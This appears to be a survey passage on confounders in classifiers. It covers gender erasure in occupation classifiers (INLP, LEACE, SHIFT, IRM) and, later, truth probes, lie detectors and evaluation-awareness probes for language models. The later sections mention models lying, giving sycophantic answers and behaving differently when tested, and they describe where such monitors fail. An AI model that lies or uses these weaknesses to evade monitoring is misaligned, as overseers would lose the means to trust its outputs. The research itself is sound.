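One experiment measured the direct effect of gender words by removing first names from the test biographies and swapping words such as "he" and "she", while leaving the career details unchanged. This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of the biographies with the word-list classifier, 12.2% with the averaged vectors and 4.6% with the neural network.

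### What remains without names and pronouns

To reduce the gaps between men and women, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" and retrained the classifiers. The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same. But the correlation between the gaps and the gender balance only fell to between 0.71 and 0.74.

The remaining text still reveals gender. On a set with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, a classifier guessed gender from the cleaned biographies with 65.5% accuracy using the word list and 68.2% using a neural network. The words "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest clues. The occupation network gave more weight to "women" when trained on texts without pronouns than on texts with them, much as the knee X-ray networks relied on another confounder when researchers blocked the first.

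Deleting every word correlated with gender would leave little text. It might also remove real evidence about the job, because men and women may have different specialties within an occupation.

### Repeated projection

Concept erasure changes the representation instead of the text. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

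1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts gender from the vectors. Let w be its weights.
2. Replace every vector x with x − (w·x / w·w)w. This removes the part of x that lies along w, so the classifier now gives everyone the same score.
3. Fit a new gender classifier on the changed vectors, project out its weights too, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing.
4. Retrain the last layer of the occupation classifier on the result.

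Each round uses the same projection that Shen and colleagues used to remove gender from an eyeglasses direction, but applies it to every representation. One round is rarely enough, because a new classifier can usually still find another direction that predicts gender. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers for biographies represented by the language model BERT.

They also noticed that gender can be impossible to predict across a whole dataset but still predictable within one occupation, such as nursing, so they trained each gender classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen occupation.

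With averaged word vectors, INLP lowered the correlation between the accuracy gaps and the gender balance from 0.896 to 0.425, although the pronouns were still in the text. Deleting names and pronouns had lowered it only to 0.71. INLP also reduced accuracy by about five percentage points.

INLP prevents only linear classifiers from recovering gender. In a separate test, classifiers had to distinguish vectors of single words associated with men from those associated with women. INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network was still 85.0% accurate.

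### When no linear classifier can read an attribute

According to *LEACE* (2023), no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess if and only if the average vectors for men and women are equal.

If the two groups have the same average vector, a linear classifier gives them the same average score, because its average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector. The usual loss functions are convex, so scores spread around an average give at least as high an expected loss as the average itself. Giving everyone that average score therefore does at least as well as the classifier. If the average vectors differ, a classifier can lower its loss by giving a little weight to the direction of the difference.

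For an attribute with two values, removing one direction, the difference between the two averages, is therefore enough. White used this same difference as an attribute vector. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found in experiments on word vectors that one such projection hides gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the rest of the space less.

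There are many linear ways to make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the average of all vectors. W whitens the data, as Holstege and colleagues did with image representations. P keeps only the part along the direction in which the whitened averages of men and women differ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes the difference. The formula needs only averages and covariances, not a series of trained classifiers.

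The following table compares the two methods on BERT's representations of the biographies. The gap is the difference between men and women in the share recognized correctly, combined over all 28 occupations as a root mean square:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
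| LEACE, occupation classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

LEACE reduces accuracy less, but most of the gap comes back when someone refits the occupation classifier on the erased vectors, probably for the reason Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed. LEACE gives men and women the same average vector over the whole dataset, but not within each occupation, and the gap is measured between men and women in the same occupation. A refitted classifier can use the remaining differences within occupations.

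### Why erasing gender also erases occupation

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains both the lost accuracy and the remaining gap with a two-dimensional example.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of biographies of nurses and professors. Each biography has coordinates (x, y), where x is 1 for nurses and 0 for professors, and y is 1 for women and 0 for men. If women make up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the professors, then 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. The women's biographies average (0.9, 1) and the men's average (0.1, 0). The difference is (0.8, 1), which has a large component along the occupation axis.

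Erasure has to remove this direction. Only one coordinate survives, x − 0.8y, which takes these values:

| | Share of people | x before | x − 0.8y after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Male nurses | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Female professors | 5% | 0 | −0.8 |
| Male professors | 45% | 0 | 0 |

Women and men now both average 0.1, as required. But female nurses and male professors, who make up 90% of the people, are only 0.2 apart instead of 1. With a little noise in the vectors, a classifier will confuse many of them. The few male nurses and female professors have moved further apart, to 1.8. Among the nurses, men and women still differ by 0.8, so anyone who knows the occupation can tell the gender from the vector.

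A more careful choice of direction can't avoid this. Even if a representation kept only occupation, women would average closer to the nurses' end, because more of them are nurses. Making the averages equal means cancelling that difference, which in the example moves every woman toward the professors. He and colleagues prove more generally that if gender and occupation are correlated, and a linear classifier can still predict occupation from the average vectors, then gender must be linearly readable either overall or within at least one occupation.

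Ravfogel and colleagues found that erasing an attribute lowered accuracy more when the attribute was more strongly correlated with the label being predicted. They trained networks to recognize the sentiment of tweets, then used INLP to erase the writer's dialect, African American or Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common among positive and negative tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the negative tweets in the other, it fell from 84% to 67%.

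Some of that 84% probably came from the dialect itself, which erasure is meant to remove. But 67% is well below the 75% that remained in the balanced case, so evidence about sentiment was missing too. The researchers fitted each dialect classifier within one sentiment, which should have left that evidence largely intact. Many rounds of projection may have removed some of it anyway, or the network may have learned less about sentiment when dialect was such a good substitute.

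### Erasing within each occupation

In TC-LEACE, He and colleagues give up on making gender unreadable overall and remove only the directions in which the averages for men and women differ among people with the same target label (here, occupation). In the example, these averages differ by (0, 1) among both nurses and professors, so the method removes y and leaves x intact. Someone who sees the result can still guess that a nurse is probably a woman, but learns nothing about gender beyond what the occupation reveals. Computing the difference of averages on balanced data, as White did for smiles, would give the same direction here.

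In one test on images, a set of chest X-rays, the target was a collapsed lung and the attribute to erase was a chest tube. About 88% of the patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasure could look successful across all patients because a classifier that tried to detect the tube from the vectors alone did worse than one that knew only the diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost on the diagnosis, and it left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis as LEACE did. On CelebA, TC-LEACE helped mainly with strongly correlated pairs of attributes.

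TC-LEACE removes at most two directions when there are two target labels. With all 28 occupations, it could have to remove up to 28 directions, and estimating each one reliably requires enough men and women in that occupation.

Another proposal, SPLINCE, equalizes the overall averages but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the target. He and colleagues point out that SPLINCE doesn't avoid the conflict, because gender must then stay readable within at least one occupation. An unregularized linear classifier refitted after SPLINCE also makes the same predictions as one refitted after LEACE.

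All of these methods require each person's gender, which developers may not have or may not be allowed to use. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) uses the person's name in place of a gender label. Its training method discourages the classifier from linking its confidence in a person's true occupation to the vector of that person's name.

### Switching off features by hand

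If every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, the labels for gender and occupation are identical. Two of the four groups are then empty, as in the COVID-19 X-rays, which makes balancing and erasure within occupations impossible. Marks and colleagues deliberately built such a dataset from the biographies to test SHIFT, a method in which a person supplies the missing information.

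SHIFT uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a language model's representation as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds the representation from the few that are active. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as sports or a grammatical form. The method has five steps:

1. Train an occupation classifier on a language model's representations of male professors and female nurses only.
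2. Find the SAE features that most affect its answers, by changing features and estimating the effect on the output.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these features and judge whether the feature is about gender or about the job.
4. Set the features about gender to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on what is left.

The test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

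Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced the second step with a cheaper one, called CircuitLasso. They fit a linear model that predicts the occupation from the features z:

minimize over a: loss(y, a·z) + λ·Σ|aᵢ|

Here y is the occupation, aᵢ is the weight of feature i, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero. The person then inspects the features with the largest weights. On the small language model Pythia-70M, this method took 37 seconds and selected 41 features, while SHIFT took 258 seconds and selected 49. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds, while SHIFT took 908. These times exclude the person's work, which may well take longer than either method.

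Their results for two models are below. In the gender column, 50% means that the classifier no longer follows gender:

| | Pythia-70M, occupation | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-2B, occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% |
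| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 50.6% | 88.7% | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.4% | 95.1% | 50.2% | 91.7% |

The biased Pythia classifier correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses. These figures assume that the gender column counts how often the classifier answers "professor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. After SHIFT and retraining, the classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data, without having seen any female professors or male nurses.

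SHIFT without retraining was much less effective on Gemma-2-2B. The classifier's predictions nearly stopped tracking gender, but its accuracy on occupations rose by only three points. Setting features to zero may have pushed all scores toward one occupation, so that the old threshold no longer separated the occupations well. Retraining sets a new threshold, which would explain why it helped so much. A simpler baseline, a linear classifier restricted to a few SAE features, was more accurate than SHIFT without retraining, at 90.5%.

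CircuitLasso was slightly more accurate than SHIFT, but Yin and colleagues regard its speed as the main result. This kind of regression tends to keep only one of several features that carry the same information, so a second gender feature could escape inspection. The figures near 50% suggest that this did little harm here.

### A benchmark score from the same task

Researchers also use this task to grade SAEs. SAEBench, a collection of tests for them, includes a score called spurious correlation removal. As Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) describe it in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, the test starts with a classifier that has learned both the target and the misleading attribute, sets a small number of features tied to the misleading one to zero, and measures how much the classifier improves. The score is

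(A_after − A_before) / (A_clean − A_before)

where A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracies before and after the change, and A_clean is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the correlation. A score of 1 means that removing the features repaired all of the damage, and 0 means that it repaired none.

The SHIFT results without retraining come to 0.86 for Pythia-70M and 0.13 for Gemma-2-2B by the same formula. These aren't official SAEBench scores, because SAEBench selects features automatically and a person chose the features for SHIFT. A good score requires an SAE that stores gender and occupation in separate features, because setting a feature that mixes the two to zero also removes evidence about the occupation.

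### Features that mix "human" with "male"

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that SAE features often mix gender with something else. They worked with images rather than biographies, using an SAE for the image-recognition model CLIP. In their view, the SAE has features for "human and male" and "human and female" rather than for gender alone, and these also respond to hair, eyes and other human traits. Removing either feature would then remove those traits too.

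To fix this, they combine the selected features into one direction. They fit a linear classifier that predicts gender from the features, then add up the features' encoder weights (the directions the features respond to), each multiplied by the feature's weight in the classifier. Male features get positive weights and female features get negative ones, so what they share cancels: (human + male) − (human + female) = male − female. They then project this direction out of the image vectors.

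On CelebA, they measured how far the gender mix of the 500 best matches for a search phrase differed from that of the dataset, where 0 means no difference. They also measured how well the vectors still distinguished hair colours in the worst group, as an AUC:

| | Gender skew | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged vectors | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Features switched off | 0.061 | 0.528 |
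| Features' directions projected out | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| One combined direction projected out | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Switching the features off, as SHIFT does, almost destroyed the information about hair colour in the worst group. The combined direction preserved that information but removed less than a third of the gender skew.

This fits the idea of mixed features without proving it. Bărbălau and colleagues offer the idea as the intuition behind their method, but they did not measure what the individual features contain. Blond hair is much more common among women than men in CelebA, so some of the 16 features selected for gender might respond only to hair colour. Removing those would lower the hair-colour score, just as removing mixed features would.

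### Comparing environments with different gender balances

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires training data from several environments, such as different countries or websites, where the confounding attribute is more strongly correlated with the target in some than in others. It searches for a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

In one hypothetical environment, 99% of the nurses are women and 99% of the physicians are men. In another, both figures are 80%. If a classifier uses only gender and the two occupations are equally common, the best log-odds of "nurse" for a woman are ln(99/1) = 4.6 in the first environment and ln(80/20) = 1.4 in the second. No single value for gender is best in both environments, but a phrase such as "patient support" can have the same best value in both, so a classifier can keep using it.

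Solving this problem exactly is impractical. The usual approximation multiplies all the classifier's scores by a number w, which is fixed at 1, and checks whether a slightly different w would lower the loss in any environment:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ·(dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²]

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, f gives the scores, and λ weights the penalty. If a classifier uses only gender and gives women log-odds of 4.6, the penalty in the second environment is positive because smaller scores would lower the loss there.

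In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on ten pairs of occupations from the biographies, each pair with one typically male and one typically female. They sampled two training environments, in which 99% and 80% of people had the gender typical of their occupation, and deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. In the test data, the correlation between gender and occupation was completely reversed. The classifier was a single linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT language model.

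| | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| All ten pairs | 43.4% | 78.8% |
| Five pairs with the most similar occupations | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Five pairs with the least similar occupations | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Physician and nurse | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| Attorney and paralegal | 8.4% | 47.1% |

IRM helped with every pair of occupations, and it helped most when the two were similar. The biographies of rappers and nurses differ so much that a classifier can rely less on gender to tell them apart. Attorneys and paralegals have similar biographies, and even with IRM the classifier misclassified more than half of them.

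When the correlation was the same in the test data as in the training data, IRM was between 2 and 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training in the researchers' experiments with artificial cues. In another test, they inserted actors' names into film reviews as misleading clues. A moderate penalty slightly improved accuracy on the test reviews. A penalty ten times as strong made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered its accuracy by about four points.

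IRM's main advantage over balancing or Group DRO is that it doesn't need gender labels during training. However, Grunenwald and colleagues used those labels to create their environments, and someone who has the labels could balance the data directly. Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare IRM with balancing or Group DRO. They cite earlier work on MultiNLI, where IRM helped little when the environments were the dataset's own genres, and more when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. A developer who has biographies from several countries can't assume that the gender balance differs enough between them, or that nurses' biographies are otherwise the same in each.

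## Truth probes in language models that pick up something else

A language model can output a false statement even when its representations contain the right answer, for example because it imitates a common misconception or because the prompt tells it to lie. Researchers would like to detect this with a truth probe, a classifier that predicts from the representations whether a statement is true. A truth direction is a direction along which the representations of true and false statements separate. The target attribute is truth, and the confounding attribute can be almost anything else that differs between the true and false examples, such as their grammar, their source or the instructions that precede them.

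### From plain statements to negated ones

The simplest method uses labelled statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). A researcher runs each statement through the model, takes the vector for the last word and fits a probe to predict the label from that vector. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, did this with Meta's LLaMA 30b. They followed the method of Azaria and Mitchell, whose probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. The statements covered seven topics, and they trained each probe on six and tested it on the seventh.

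A new topic can reveal a probe that has learned something about cities or animals. It can't reveal a probe that fails on negation, because nearly all the statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore also tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows accuracy for vectors from three of the model's 60 layers, where chance is about 50%:

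| | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, after training with some negated statements | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Statements about companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated statements about companies | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated fact only when it was wrong about the original, which is about 18% of the time. The actual accuracies lie between 18% and chance, so the negation somewhat affected the probes' answers, but not enough to make them reliable.

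Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not much beyond them. They took the poor results after extra training as further evidence. However, only about 3% of the training statements in the third row were negated (550 of more than 16,000). A group this small has little influence on ordinary training, as with the blond men in CelebA.

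### Searching without labels

Labels come from people, who can be wrong and who can't label questions that they are unable to answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No".
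2. Take the model's vector for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector from all the "No" vectors, so that the difference between the two words disappears.
3. Fit a linear probe that turns each vector into a probability p that the text is true, by minimizing the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is zero, which rules out assigning 50% to everything.

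Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS doesn't identify which of its two answers means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

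Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the formula without tracking truth. For any yes/no property h of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe that outputs h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻ makes both terms zero. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can produce these outputs or that training would find them, so the researchers also ran experiments.

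In one experiment, the language model Chinchilla read film reviews, and the task was to tell whether each was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many of the 50 training runs, CCS instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Two standard methods for finding structure in data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, also separated the prompts by the added word.

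The smile vector and the hair-colour classifiers picked up a confounding attribute because it predicted the label, but the words here were unrelated to the reviews, so balancing the data would not change the result. The probe is trained without labels, so nothing in its training specifies the target feature, and it finds whichever feature is most prominent.

The probe must have used a direction that combines the final word with the answer, scoring "positive" high after one word and low after the other. A direction for "Banana" alone would give both texts of a pair the same score, since they end in the same word, and this would violate the first term of the formula.

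In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice and said that everyone copies her answers. Her opinion was therefore a good guide to how the text would continue, but not to the truth. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt only described Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions where it differed from the correct answer.

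*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the second step of CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

### One direction for truth and one that reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They model the vector of a statement as

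a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average vector for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

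Among affirmative statements, the average true vector minus the average false vector is 2(t_G + t_P). White's recipe for the smile vector would therefore give t_G + t_P, apart from its length. Among negated statements, the same difference is 2(t_G − t_P). A probe that uses t_G + t_P separates true from false negated statements by an amount proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

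If t_P is as long as t_G, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks the false ones above the true ones.

If a share q of both the true and the false statements is negated, the difference of averages is t_G + (1 − 2q)t_P. When half are negated, t_P cancels out, just as gender did when White balanced his faces. In Levinstein and Herrmann's training data, 3% of the statements were negated, which would give t_G + 0.93t_P. Their probes weren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it may explain why the extra statements helped so little.

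Bürger and colleagues tested the two-direction model on Llama 3 8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics. They estimated both directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction classified both kinds of statement well, but the polarity-sensitive direction worked well only on affirmative statements and misclassified nearly every negated one. They found the same structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B.

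They built a classifier called TTPD on t_G, which also estimates whether a statement is negated and adjusts its threshold accordingly. The table compares its accuracy with that of two other probes trained on affirmative and negated statements:

| | New topics | Statements joined by "and" or "or" | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 75.1% | 95% |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.2% | 79% |
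| CCS | 82.3% | 69.7% | 73% |

Balanced training data were enough for logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, to match TTPD on new topics. TTPD did better on sentences and situations unlike those in the training data.

The role-play scenarios gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one, it played an estate agent who had to sell a house with hidden termites. Bürger and colleagues collected 208 replies and based the 95% figure on the half (104) that were clearly lies or clearly truthful. They classed the rest as ambiguous or unsuitable. In the paper's final version, they report 94%.

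Like negation, features that indicate truth only within one topic can confound a probe. After the researchers projected out both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so the vectors contained such features for that topic. This is why they used the same number of statements from each topic.

### The balance shifts from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues used only layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on other such statements. On negated statements, its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

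The formula predicts this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G only about 10%, so |t_G|² − |t_P|² should be negative. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, so a probe trained on affirmative statements shouldn't separate negated ones at all, which is what Bürger and colleagues found there. In the middle layers, t_G explains more than t_P, and the same kind of probe works on negated statements too.

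Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. A developer could therefore avoid the negation problem in this model by probing a later layer. This may not work in other models, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did poorly on negated statements in all three late layers they tested in LLaMA 30b.

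### Lie detectors that follow instructions

Many probes are meant to detect a model's own lies. To get examples, researchers often tell the model to be honest in one prompt and to lie in another. The label then matches the instruction perfectly, and the instruction is easy to detect in the model's activations, so the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes experiments in which linear probes could predict the answer a model had been told to give, whether the instruction was to be truthful or deceptive.

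*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers from models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each question had a false answer from the character and a true one from the model's ordinary assistant persona. Most of the probes distinguished the two well. But only the false answers followed a character prompt, so the prompt itself revealed the label. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both answers placed after the same character prompt.

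They also built three tests in which truth goes against a suspected confounder:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a false answer.
- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 is "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

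The table shows AUCs for four of the eight probes and a new one, all on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
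| True and false answers in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored clearly below chance on compliance, some of them far below. The eighth did well on compliance but got every comparison wrong on persona belief. The first row shows that balancing negation doesn't help with the compliance confounder. In that probe's training data, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a true statement also complies with the request and a false one doesn't.

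The new probe is trained on similar facts, plus questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The label still depends only on whether the answer is correct. The added questions make up a third of the training data, so truth and compliance still usually match, but a probe that relied on compliance would misclassify that third.

The new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data around the same confounders. Its score of 0.98 on the characters' answers is better evidence, because the training data contains no such characters. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests, but its AUC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

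### Which answer is the lie?

Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, made the opposite choice for one dataset, where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest and a true statement counts as the lie because it violates what the user expects. A probe that tracks compliance with the prompt would fail von Klinski and colleagues' test but pass this one. Whether compliance is a confounding attribute or part of the target therefore depends on which kind of lie the probe should detect.

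The labels can also misstate what the model knows. *Did you lie?* (2026), the source of the probe that uses this question, warns that models trained to lie for such experiments may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Von Klinski and colleagues guarded against this by asking each question five times under the ordinary assistant prompt and dropping those the model didn't answer correctly.

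Testing on new topics can miss a dataset correlation in probes for lies, just as it can in probes for plain statements. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. As a stricter test, it suggests training the probe on one format of deception and testing it on another.

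### Recognizing a test by its format

Models may behave differently when they are being tested, so researchers also look for a direction that separates tests from real use. They usually train a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as four answer options, that chat messages usually lack.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by rewriting real users' messages as benchmark questions. The messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with a chatbot. For tests without the usual format, Devbunova took opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogues. The table shows how often each probe classified the prompts as tests:

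| | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | ShareGPT messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Test | Test | Real use | Real use |
| Usual training data | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output followed the format almost perfectly. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat messages in the training data. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic style without the benchmark format barely changed the probe's output.

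The second probe may have learned to identify the source of a prompt rather than to distinguish tests from real use. All of the examples of real use, and none of the tests, came from ShareGPT. Nothing in the opening line of an everyday dialogue shows that it belongs to a benchmark, so it is hard to see how the model could have recognized all of the MuTual lines as tests. The probe also classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. A better check would be to use test prompts and real messages from the same source, or to try the probe on sources that were not in its training data.

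Matched pairs are another control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, where only one prompt in each pair mentions a benchmark or test. As with White's blurred photographs, whatever the two versions share cancels out. The wording that marks a test remains, so the direction may represent mentions of tests and miss a test that isn't labeled as one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with random directions and with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. These comparisons can rule out the simplest shortcuts, but not format or source.

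*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests how well ten probes predict when a specially trained model will output a marker. Four directions from contrasting prompts had median AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets, about the same as guessing. One of them reached 0.93 on a single benchmark, so it would have looked excellent if tested only there. The best of the ten probes had a median of 0.66.

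### How far truth directions generalize

Some truth probes do work on material that shares neither topic nor wording with their training data. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on simple sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and it separated true from false statements about cities, including negated statements and pairs of statements joined by "and", with an average AUC of 0.96. Ying and colleagues built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others.

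A correlation in the training data may also explain why a model would develop a general truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on data in which true statements appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Keeping track of truth helps predict the next word in such data, and the model developed a linear truth direction.

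Truth probes can fail on harder versions of the task they were trained on. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 when the list grew to five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that probes with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.98 also got steadily worse as the statements moved further from familiar phrasing. The models' own judgments of whether the statements were true got worse even faster, so the problem is probably partly in the models' representations.

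Ying and colleagues' probes for the five kinds of truth also failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probes' AUC was about 0.55 on these lies and on the dataset where the user expects dishonesty. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that the diversity of the datasets mattered more for generalization than the amount of data.

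A probe that works on every kind of truth may be adding up separate directions for each kind rather than using a single general one. The vectors in Ying and colleagues' main model have 8,192 entries, which is more than enough for this. Ying and colleagues suggest this to explain a result from a smaller model. They changed the model's activity along different directions and measured its preference for correct answers over wrong ones. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. However, the questions were all factual and the general direction also had to cover sycophancy, so the comparison favours the specific directions.

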